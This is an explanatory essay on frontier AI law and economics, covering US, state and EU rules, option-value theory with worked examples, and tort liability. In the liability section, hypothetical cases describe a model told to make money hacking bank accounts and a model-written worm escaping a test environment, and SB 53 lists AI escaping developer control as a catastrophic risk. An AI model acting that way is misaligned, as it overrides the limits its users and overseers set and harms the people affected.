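# Whether early legal latitude for frontier AI development is justified under uncertainty

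## What early legal latitude is and how much of it frontier developers have

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Developers make such a model by adjusting a vast number of numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts text and other data well. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Because developers don't program the model's abilities directly, they learn much of what it can do only by testing it after training.

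The effects of frontier AI are also hard to foresee because they depend on who uses a model and how everyone else reacts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. That ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Testing the model alone can't show which effect will be larger, because that depends on who gets the model first and how quickly companies install repairs.

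Early legal latitude is developers' freedom from new binding duties, or from liability, while a technology's effects are still poorly known. A government may grant it deliberately or allow it by failing to act. The term "light touch" covers at least five legal arrangements, though politicians tend to use it as if it meant one policy.

### Five forms of latitude

Like most new technologies, frontier AI started out with no law written for it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US law designed for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Before that, no US statute even required developers to publish a safety plan.

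Preemption removes rules that other lawmakers have made or were about to make. In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which displaces only weaker ones. If it sets a ceiling without imposing federal duties, developers are freer than they were before. An early version of the 2025 federal budget bill contained such a ceiling, a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged that the ban would have virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation without replacing it.

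A liability shield limits when injured people can sue. The best-known American example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from most suits over what their users post. A shield can give a company more latitude than the absence of regulation does, because a company with no regulator can still be held liable in court.

Some governments prefer a sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign time-limited agreements for such trials.

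Finally, a legislature can pass a rule and delay its start. Colorado enacted an AI Act in 2024 that dealt mainly with automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The state postponed the start to June 2026, and on May 14, 2026, before the original duties took effect, the governor signed a milder replacement centered on notifying the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements."

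These arrangements end in different ways, which affects any claim that latitude is temporary. A sandbox agreement expires on a set date. A state with no rule can pass one in its next legislative session. A state under a federal ceiling cannot do so until Congress changes the law or the ceiling expires, whatever the state has learned in the meantime.

### What latitude leaves in place

General law still applies to a developer with no AI-specific duties. Under tort law, a person can sue a company whose carelessness or defective product caused harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed. Consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers about what their products do, and criminal law covers fraud and breaking into computers. Of the five forms of latitude, only a liability shield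 is aimed at limiting this general law, though a broadly worded preemption clause or sandbox waiver could also limit it.

General law still has gaps. It applies mostly after an injury, and the victim must trace the harm to a particular company's fault, which is difficult when a third party used the model and the developer holds the records. Even then, the victim can recover no more than the company can pay. Tort law also doesn't require anyone to tell the government when a model shows a dangerous ability in testing. The frontier AI laws of the past two years are mainly meant to fill that last gap.

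### The federal position in the United States

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by early December 2026. The closest it came to a national policy was the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the measure, had argued that state regulation would slow the market's growth. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Republican leaders tried again that November through the annual defense bill and also failed.

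The lopsided vote is weaker evidence against preemption than it looks, because the Senate rejected a moratorium that had no substantive federal policy attached. LawAI points out that many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats still regarded preemption as a priority, and concludes that any new moratorium would need some such policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred any state whose AI laws count as "onerous" from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat a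 law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

None of this is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law. That leaves the administration to press states with lawsuits and money, which may still work. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. But Colorado's legislators had been reconsidering the act since 2025, so it is hard to say how much the suits contributed.

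The same administration has shown that it will restrain a developer when a model alarms it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, describes what happened after Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the White House was studying an order to require that models with significant security implications be proven safe before release. The order issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme, under which companies may give the government early access. Five developers now have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models. But on June 12 the government also used export controls, which required no AI statute, to impose a binding restriction on a frontier developer. The directive blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another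 Anthropic model, Fable.

### What California and New York require

The two main state laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down and cloud companies to check who their customers were. Critics objected that it also created new liability for harm. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove as dangerous.

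SB 53, its successor, has applied since January 2026 and relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what protections it uses and how it guards its models against theft. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a system that escapes its developer's control. The law does not specify what standards the framework must contain, but a company must follow the framework it publishes, and must publish and justify any change within thirty days. The duty extends to models that only the company's staff use, and the company must periodically send the state an assessment of the risks from that use.

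New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach and applies from January 2027. The table compares the two laws with the European rules, drawing on CSIS and Singer and Phillips-Robins. FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are the basic arithmetic steps of training, and their total is a rough measure of a model's scale.

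| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (top tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ FLOPs | Same test | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOPs, or of smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions allowed | Published, with redactions allowed | Risk assessment and mitigation, with details in a voluntary code |
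| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional; the developer says whether it used any | Optional; the developer says whether it used any | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks | None | Yes, through a separate EU directive |

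Developers keep much of their latitude under these laws. Neither state licenses developers or approves models before release. Both legislatures considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement before the final text, although Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, approved in 2026. California's highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. CSIS finds that the more burdensome state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice passed. Such a law can stop a company from quietly abandoning its own safety plan, but it does little about a plan that was weak to begin with. A 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gives some reason for concern about weak plans. It found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities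 linked to large-scale risks.

It is also unclear which developers the thresholds cover. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ FLOPs (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). That is probably an undercount, since companies rarely publish training figures for their newest models. Better methods may also produce dangerous abilities with less computation than the thresholds specify. California requires its technology department to report each year, from 2027, on whether the definitions need changing.

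### The European Union

The EU has written the most extensive binding duties. Under its AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. These risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American state laws leave out. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, including developers based in the United States.

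Even in the EU, providers had some latitude at first. Their duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no power to enforce them for a year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

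For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum penalty in Europe would be $300 million. The company therefore has a good deal of latitude in Texas, somewhat less in California and much less in Europe for the same model.

### After the midterm elections

The American position may soon change. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

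The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with others in July. Its sponsors took it from the broader Great American AI Act, a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers in those areas, though general law would still apply. On November 19, Trahan called instead for a federal minimum standard that would let more protective state laws survive. The choice matters a great deal to California and New York, whose laws cover these subjects.

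Senate Democrats have no agreed bill. In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked the two contenders for majority leader for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation." The letter proposes a select committee on AI and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human direction. Public opinion gives such proposals some support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though the figure is that high mostly because the word "guardrails" commits people to so little. Any bill will also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

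Supporters of latitude argue that a government should not bind developers before it knows what the harms are, because it can add duties later but may never recover the benefits that premature rules destroy. Critics doubt that anyone will still be able to add those duties once the systems are widespread and the companies behind them have become too powerful to hold to account.

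## What option value is and which choice preserves it

The supporters' case relies on option value, which is the extra worth of a choice that lets someone decide again later with better information. A person who moves to a new city may rent for a year before buying a house. During that year she learns the neighborhoods, which may save her from an expensive mistake, even if the rent looks like a waste when she buys the house she would have bought anyway.

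A government can revise either policy on frontier AI later, by regulating developers it had left free or by repealing a rule it had imposed. Economists worked out the value of being able to make such a second decision by studying land, factories and pollution.

### From forests to factories

Option value began as an argument for leaving land undeveloped. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area whose future value is uncertain. Development is permanent, but estimates of the land's value will improve with time. The usual method at the time was to compare the average benefit of developing with that of preserving. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method favors development too much, because it ignores that a planner who leaves the land wild can use the later estimates to decide whether to develop it.

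Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain amounts with their averages will make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are indifferent to risk. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies the argument to regulation instead of development, opposing early AI bills on the ground that regulators hold a "regulatory real option" to act later.

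Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the land problem in two periods. If the planner develops in the first period, there is nothing left to decide in the second, so new information is useless. If the planner preserves the land, the option value is

E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]).

Here W is the second-period benefit of wild land, D is the benefit of developed land, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average benefit if the planner learns the facts before picking the better use, and the second is the average benefit if the planner has to pick the use that is better on average without learning them. The first term can't be smaller than the second, because a planner who learns the facts is free to ignore them. Option value is therefore never negative, though it is zero if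 no news arrives or if no possible news would change the choice.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought a parallel theory of business investment to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. According to Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991), the theory applies to most investment because a firm can't get its money back and can usually delay spending it.

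Fisher describes a simple version of their model, in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose, for illustration, that the factory costs $880 and a widget sells for $100 this year. From next year on, the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 percent.

If the firm builds now, it earns $100 at once and an average of $100 in every later year. That income is worth $1,100 today, so the firm gains $220 after paying for the factory, enough to pass a standard investment test. If it waits a year, it can see the price before deciding. At $150, the factory is worth $1,650 and the firm gains $770 by building it. At $50, the factory is worth only $550, so the firm doesn't build. A 50% chance of gaining $770 next year is worth $350 today, which is $130 more than the gain from building now.

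### Why delay and caution are different things

The gain comes from what the firm learns while it waits. If it waited a year and learned nothing, it would still build, expecting the same average price, and make the same $220 a year late, which is worth $200 today. The delay costs the firm $20, and the information adds $150.

Economists have used "option value" for both the $150 and the $130. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two measures differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning for someone who waits, here $150. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from being able to wait, here $130. A firm deciding whether to build now has to compare its $220 profit with everything it could get by waiting, which is the $150 plus the $200 it could earn by building next year without learning anything. If it compared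 the $220 with the $150 alone, it would wrongly build at once.

The same reasoning applies to a government that postpones a rule. If it gathers no information in the meantime, or can't act on what it gathers, it accepts the drawbacks of delay without any benefit.

Option value also doesn't depend on risk aversion, the willingness to accept a lower average return to avoid a gamble. The firm in the example cares only about its average return, and it still does better to wait. An older concept, also called option value, did depend on risk aversion and could be negative, so Arrow and Fisher named theirs "quasi-option value." The OECD still uses that name and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

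Even with all three, the conclusion doesn't always follow. The early proofs dealt with all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road, and economists doubted that the result would carry over to the many policies that come in degrees. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than they had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

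### Two irreversibilities

In the forest example, only development is permanent, so not developing clearly keeps the future open. Regulation is harder to analyze because acting and waiting can both have permanent effects. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, the draft of an article published in 2000) describes two irreversibilities that "work in opposite directions."

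Environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, one in the cost of complying and one in the damage. A coal-burning power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the expense if the smoke turns out to do little harm. This sunk cost gives the government a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, and some ecosystems never recover. A rule adopted now prevents damage that no later rule can reverse. Pindyck calls this a "sunk benefit," and it gives the government a reason to act.

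We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Pindyck cites work by the economist Charles Kolstad on a pollutant that never goes away. If the policy has no sunk costs, faster learning means society should pollute less at first, as Arrow and Fisher would predict. If part of the policy's cost is sunk, uncertainty may justify either more or less pollution at first.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) works through a case in which the two effects nearly cancel. A policy would cost $2 billion, all of it sunk, and would eliminate annual emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. After ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate, which converts future amounts into present ones, is 4 percent.

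Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy's benefits are $2.5 billion and the government should adopt it now. But the government could wait ten years and adopt it only if the damage rises to $30. Acting now prevents $1.243 billion in expected damage but gives up $1.330 billion in expected savings from waiting, so waiting is slightly better. The table shows the results when Pindyck changes one assumption at a time.

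| Assumption | Savings given up by acting now | Damage prevented by acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait, by $87 million |
| Pollutant decays by 1 percent a year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now, by $162 million |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait, by $506 million |
| Government can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now, by $98 million |

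Acting now becomes the better choice if the damage lasts longer or if the government can mostly undo the policy. Greater uncertainty favors waiting only when the policy is hard to undo. If the government can recover 90 percent of the cost, acting now is better by $98 million, whether the two possible levels of later damage are $10 and $30 or $0 and $40.

Raising the worst-case damage from $30 to $40 while keeping the average at $20 makes waiting more attractive because it also lowers the damage in the good case. A government that waits will adopt the policy in the bad case anyway, but in the good case, a government that acted early has spent $2 billion to stop a harmless pollutant. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle." It should not be applied directly to frontier AI, because the model assumes that each ton does a steady $20 of damage a year until the decision, so no catastrophe can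 happen while the government waits.

In Pindyck's earlier paper, the government can adopt the policy at any time, and the case for waiting is stronger. In one example, the policy would pay for itself under certainty once annual damage reached $16 a ton. If damage is expected to fluctuate by 20 percent a year, the government should wait until annual damage reaches $32 a ton. A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, corrected the paper's solution for damage that rises with the square of pollution but confirmed the simpler case behind these numbers.

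The doubling follows from assuming that adoption commits society to the whole future cost, while a month of inaction adds a month of pollution, after which the government can decide again. Pindyck thinks environmental rules often are that permanent, but concedes that treating all their costs as sunk "may be extreme."

A 2023 draft of US federal guidance for regulators warned that the costs of delay "may be especially high when regulating to protect against irreversible harms." The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* quotes the passage.

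### When waiting is a real option

Economists use the term "real option" for an opportunity to invest or change course, by analogy with financial options. The buyer of a stock option pays a small sum for the right to buy shares at a fixed price before a fixed date. If the shares do badly, the buyer lets the option expire and loses only what it cost. The buyer can't affect the share price but can check it every day.

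Few decisions outside finance are as clear-cut as a financial option. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object that managers use the term "real option" for almost any series of investments. They argue that paying in stages gives a firm flexibility only if it has the power to abandon the project, and that a firm that never uses that power has just paid for the whole project in installments.

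*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, condenses the argument into three conditions: a credible right to act later, a bounded loss in the meantime and a meaningful decision when the time comes. Its example of a bounded loss is a pilot project, since a company that abandons one loses only what the pilot cost.

Early latitude may fail any of these conditions. A federal ceiling takes away the states' right to act later. The loss is not bounded if a harmful system can do unlimited damage before anyone restrains it. There may be no meaningful later decision if the government never sets a date for one, or if everyone involved already knows the outcome.

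The last failure is common even inside companies, where executives have full authority to cancel a project. Adner and Levinthal give three reasons. A trial can show that a technology works, but it can't show that the technology never will, because more money or a different market might have rescued it. Most projects have no expiry date that forces a decision. And the managers who know a project best also have careers that depend on it, so they argue for another chance. Staff at one technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally marked for termination but kept running.

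The same problem could arise with an exemption for AI developers. After a serious incident, a developer can usually say that the next model will fix the fault, and nobody can prove otherwise in advance. The developer also knows more about the system than the officials who must decide whether to end the exemption, and has more to lose if they do.

Adner and Levinthal recommend deciding in advance what would count as failure and when to stop. They acknowledge that rigid criteria would throw away the discoveries that sometimes come from projects that fail at their original purpose. *Real options as engines of choice and heterogeneity* (2004), a published reply, argues that such narrow boundaries are inconsistent with the theory, because option value exists wherever there are future choices and a potential for proprietary access to the results. This is a reasonable defense of how companies use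 the idea, but it is less useful to a government, which doesn't own the results and is trying to protect people who never agreed to the experiment.

Adner and Levinthal also distinguish the "wait and see" of someone holding a stock option from the "act and see" of a firm developing a new technology, whose own work changes what it will later have to judge. When a government grants latitude, developers are acting the whole time, even if the government thinks of itself as waiting. They build systems and win customers, so the industry the government eventually has to decide about will differ from the one it exempted.

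### An illustration with two periods

A small example illustrates the choice between latitude and an early rule. Its numbers are invented, and it measures benefit to society in arbitrary units. It has two periods and no discounting. Frontier AI is benign with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. Everyone learns which it is after the first period under either policy. This assumption is generous, since some harms may appear only after developers deploy a system widely.

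| Policy in force for one period | If AI is benign | If AI is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Rule | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |

The rule reduces society's benefit by 4 units if AI is benign and prevents 20 units of harm if AI is harmful. If the government had to choose for one period only, it should choose the rule, because the expected net benefit is 4.8 units with the rule and 4 without it.

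With two periods, the government can try to correct its first choice, but it may not succeed. The withdrawal chance, q, is the probability that the government ends latitude in time if AI proves harmful. The repeal chance, r, is the probability that it removes the rule if AI proves benign.

Suppose the government starts with latitude, which yields an average of 4 in the first period. If AI is benign, latitude continues and yields 10, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the average. If AI is harmful, the government switches to the rule with probability q and the loss stops. Otherwise society loses another 20, which adds 0.2 × (1 − q) × (−20) = −4 + 4q. The total is 8 + 4q.

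Now suppose it starts with the rule, which yields an average of 4.8 in the first period. If AI is harmful, the rule stays and yields 0. If AI is benign, the second period yields 10 with repeal and 6 without it. This adds an average of 0.8 × (6 + 4r) = 4.8 + 3.2r, for a total of 9.6 + 3.2r.

Latitude is the better start only if 8 + 4q > 9.6 + 3.2r, which simplifies to q > 0.4 + 0.8r.

| Repeal chance (r) | Value of starting with the rule | Withdrawal chance (q) that latitude needs |
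|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | Above 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | Above 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 12 | Above 1, which is impossible |

If early rules are permanent, the supporters of latitude have a good argument. Their case requires only a 40 percent chance that the government will withdraw latitude in time, even though the rule would be the better choice if only a single period counted. If the government has an even chance of repealing an unnecessary rule, the chance of timely withdrawal must exceed 80 percent. If the chance of repeal is 75 percent, latitude can at most tie with the rule, and only if timely withdrawal is certain.

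The terms 4q and 3.2r are the option values of starting with latitude and starting with the rule. If the government could never revise its choice, latitude would be worth 8 and the rule 9.6. The chance to withdraw latitude adds at most 4 units, because there is a 0.2 chance of avoiding a loss of 20. The chance to repeal the rule adds at most 3.2, because there is a 0.8 chance of recovering a benefit of 4. With stakes this similar, option value favors whichever choice is easier to undo. If both are equally easy to undo, latitude is always worth less than the rule in this example, because its option value is only slightly larger and it starts 1.6 units behind.

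Waiting keeps options open, but so does a rule that the government can repeal. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment that policymakers can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives.

The result also depends heavily on the probability that AI is benign. If that probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, latitude wins even in a single period, by 7 to 5.4. Over two periods, even latitude that the government can never withdraw beats any rule with a repeal chance below about 89 percent. At that probability, the case for latitude doesn't depend on option value.

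Pindyck's two irreversibilities move the threshold for choosing latitude in opposite directions. The example has so far assumed that withdrawal stops all further harm. If half of the second-period loss continues instead, perhaps because copies of a harmful model are still circulating, latitude is worth only 8 + 2q, and it is the better choice only if q is greater than 0.8 + 1.6r. The chance of withdrawal must then be above 80 percent even when the alternative is a permanent rule, and latitude is never better once the chance of repeal reaches 12.5 percent. Sunk costs from restriction lower the threshold. If withdrawal works fully but repeal restores only half of the lost benefit, perhaps because developers have abandoned products that they can't quickly revive, the threshold falls to 0.4 + 0.4r. Latitude is then better than even a rule with a 75 percent chance of repeal, as long as its own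 chance of withdrawal is above 70 percent.

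## The argument for latitude, premise by premise

Supporters of early latitude rarely make their whole case in one place. Rinehart compares regulators to investors who hold an option. Lawyers argue that courts and agencies already have power over AI companies, and policy analysts add that the government can move quickly if a danger appears.

The fullest version comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), in comments to the White House's science office. ICLE recommends "strategic forbearance," in which officials would apply general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, and put off writing AI-specific rules while they gather evidence. ICLE argues that this differs from doing nothing, and cites commercial spaceflight, where Congress postponed most passenger-safety rules but had a regulator oversee every launch.

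Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, compares a similar default to the presumption of innocence. Under "permissionless innovation," the law presumes that a new AI product is innocent until someone proves it guilty, whereas the precautionary principle reverses that presumption. Thierer (2024) told Congress that American policymakers had let digital technologies be "born free" and dealt with problems afterwards. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat."

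A presumption of innocence determines who has to produce the evidence. A prosecutor has the power to search for it, but a government that has imposed no duties on frontier developers relies largely on what they choose to disclose.

### The six premises

Put together, the argument has six premises.

1. Nobody yet knows what effects frontier AI will have.
2. Leaving developers free produces information about those effects.
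3. Early rules are hard to undo.
4. Harm in the meantime is limited, and existing law covers it.
5. Early rules would destroy large benefits.
6. Once evidence of serious harm appears, the government will act in time.

ICLE supports premise 1 by pointing out that AI ranges from factory quality control to models that write code. An early rule may ban useful products while missing harmful ones. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave a more specific example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. Future models may learn new skills on the job either by keeping far more text in context or by continually changing their own weights. The second kind would need quite different supervision, and Ball doesn't want lawmakers to guess which kind will arrive.

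He also warned that "regulation invites path dependency," which is a version of premise 3. ICLE quotes two scholars, Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who similarly argue that a bad rule keeps the force of law, unlike a bad product, which customers abandon.

The two-period example from the discussion of option value shows why the conclusion needs all six premises. In the best case for latitude, the government never repeals an early rule (r = 0) and always withdraws latitude in time (q = 1). Latitude is then worth 12 units and the rule 9.6. The table weakens one premise at a time and holds everything else fixed.

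| Premise weakened | New assumption | Latitude | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best case for latitude | 12 | 9.6 |
| 2 | No news arrives, so the government keeps its first choice | 8 | 9.6 |
| 3 | The government always repeals an unnecessary rule | 12 | 12.8 |
| 4 | Harmful AI does 40 units of damage per period instead of 20 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 5 | The rule costs 1 unit per period if AI is benign, instead of 4 | 12 | 14.4 |
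| 6 | The government never withdraws latitude | 8 | 9.6 |

The rule does best in every row except the top one. The table omits Premise 1 because a government that already knew the effects would choose the right policy without waiting.

These premises come in degrees, so a strong one can partly make up for a weak one. For example, someone confident enough that AI is benign can favor latitude without appealing to option value.

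Premise 4 concerns the harm that occurs while the government waits, and premise 6 concerns whether the government will eventually act. If both premises are wrong, latitude is dangerous even if everyone learns a great deal from it.

### Does existing law cover the harm?

Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection, product recalls and a body of discrimination cases. ICLE describes cases in which agencies used some of this law against companies and did not need a statute about AI. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its software could do a lawyer's job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software allegedly rejected older applicants automatically.

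In both cases a known company had used its own software to deceive or exclude people who could be found and compensated. The same laws are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that helps a stranger attack a hospital. The main existing law for that kind of harm is tort.

Tort law does apply to frontier developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three cases in which the developer could plausibly be liable. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from their test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without reasonable safeguards.

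Victims would still have to prove that a particular AI model contributed to their harm. A woman whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Victims of the attacks the FBI described on December 5, 2026 have nobody obvious to sue. The FBI warned that hackers were using AI against governments and companies, but it named no attackers and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

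Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach judgment and that most viable claims settle first, so judges get few chances to say what care a developer owes. Legislation would help, because courts treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Without such statutes, plaintiffs have to establish the standard of care some other way, which makes existing law weaker.

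Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests a model and finds a serious risk has created evidence that the model can cause harm and that the company knew it. A plaintiff can use that evidence to prove causation and seek punitive damages. Testing also helps a company show that it was careful, so liability also gives it a reason to test. But regulators can demand reports or recalls from the makers of cars and chemicals whatever the legal risk, while American frontier developers mostly decide for themselves what to test.

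The need to prove causation may encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of who used it and how. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model privately, and a victim of a cyberattack will struggle to show which model the attacker used. The risk that a jury will find the release careless discourages publishing the weights, but only under a negligence rule.

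Ramakrishnan infers these effects from incentives and from litigation over toxic substances, so their size in AI is uncertain. Lawsuits can also reveal information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before releasing the chatbot he used. If true, that is useful for the public to know, but the lawsuit came after his death.

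Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed a developer's assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion but earns more. The riskier release adds $40 billion in expected damage. A developer that must pay for all harm regardless of fault loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it some reason, since extra care might persuade a jury that it isn't liable. Under any rule, a developer that already faces a ruinous judgment may gamble on something riskier to stay in business.

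Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, has more faith in the courts. Rules made in advance require lawmakers to agree on how dangerous AI is, and they don't agree. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because a developer pays only when someone is hurt and pays more when the harm is greater. It also protects bystanders, who can't punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere. This is a good answer to the objection that liability is one more premature rule. Weil opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws partly because it threatened liability rules that states were beginning to write.

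Yet Weil doesn't think current law is enough either. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system. He therefore favors strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm its system causes, however careful it was. A Rhode Island bill he helped design would hold a developer liable if its model did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could have foreseen it.

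Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. A jury can decide that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless, and a developer that argued it couldn't have prevented the harm would risk punitive damages. In the suits Ramakrishnan examined, developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

The two scholars agree about premise 4, though. Weil wants legislatures to change the liability rules, and Ramakrishnan wants officials or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. A supporter of latitude could accept Weil's proposal and still oppose rules made in advance. California did the opposite in SB 53, which dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

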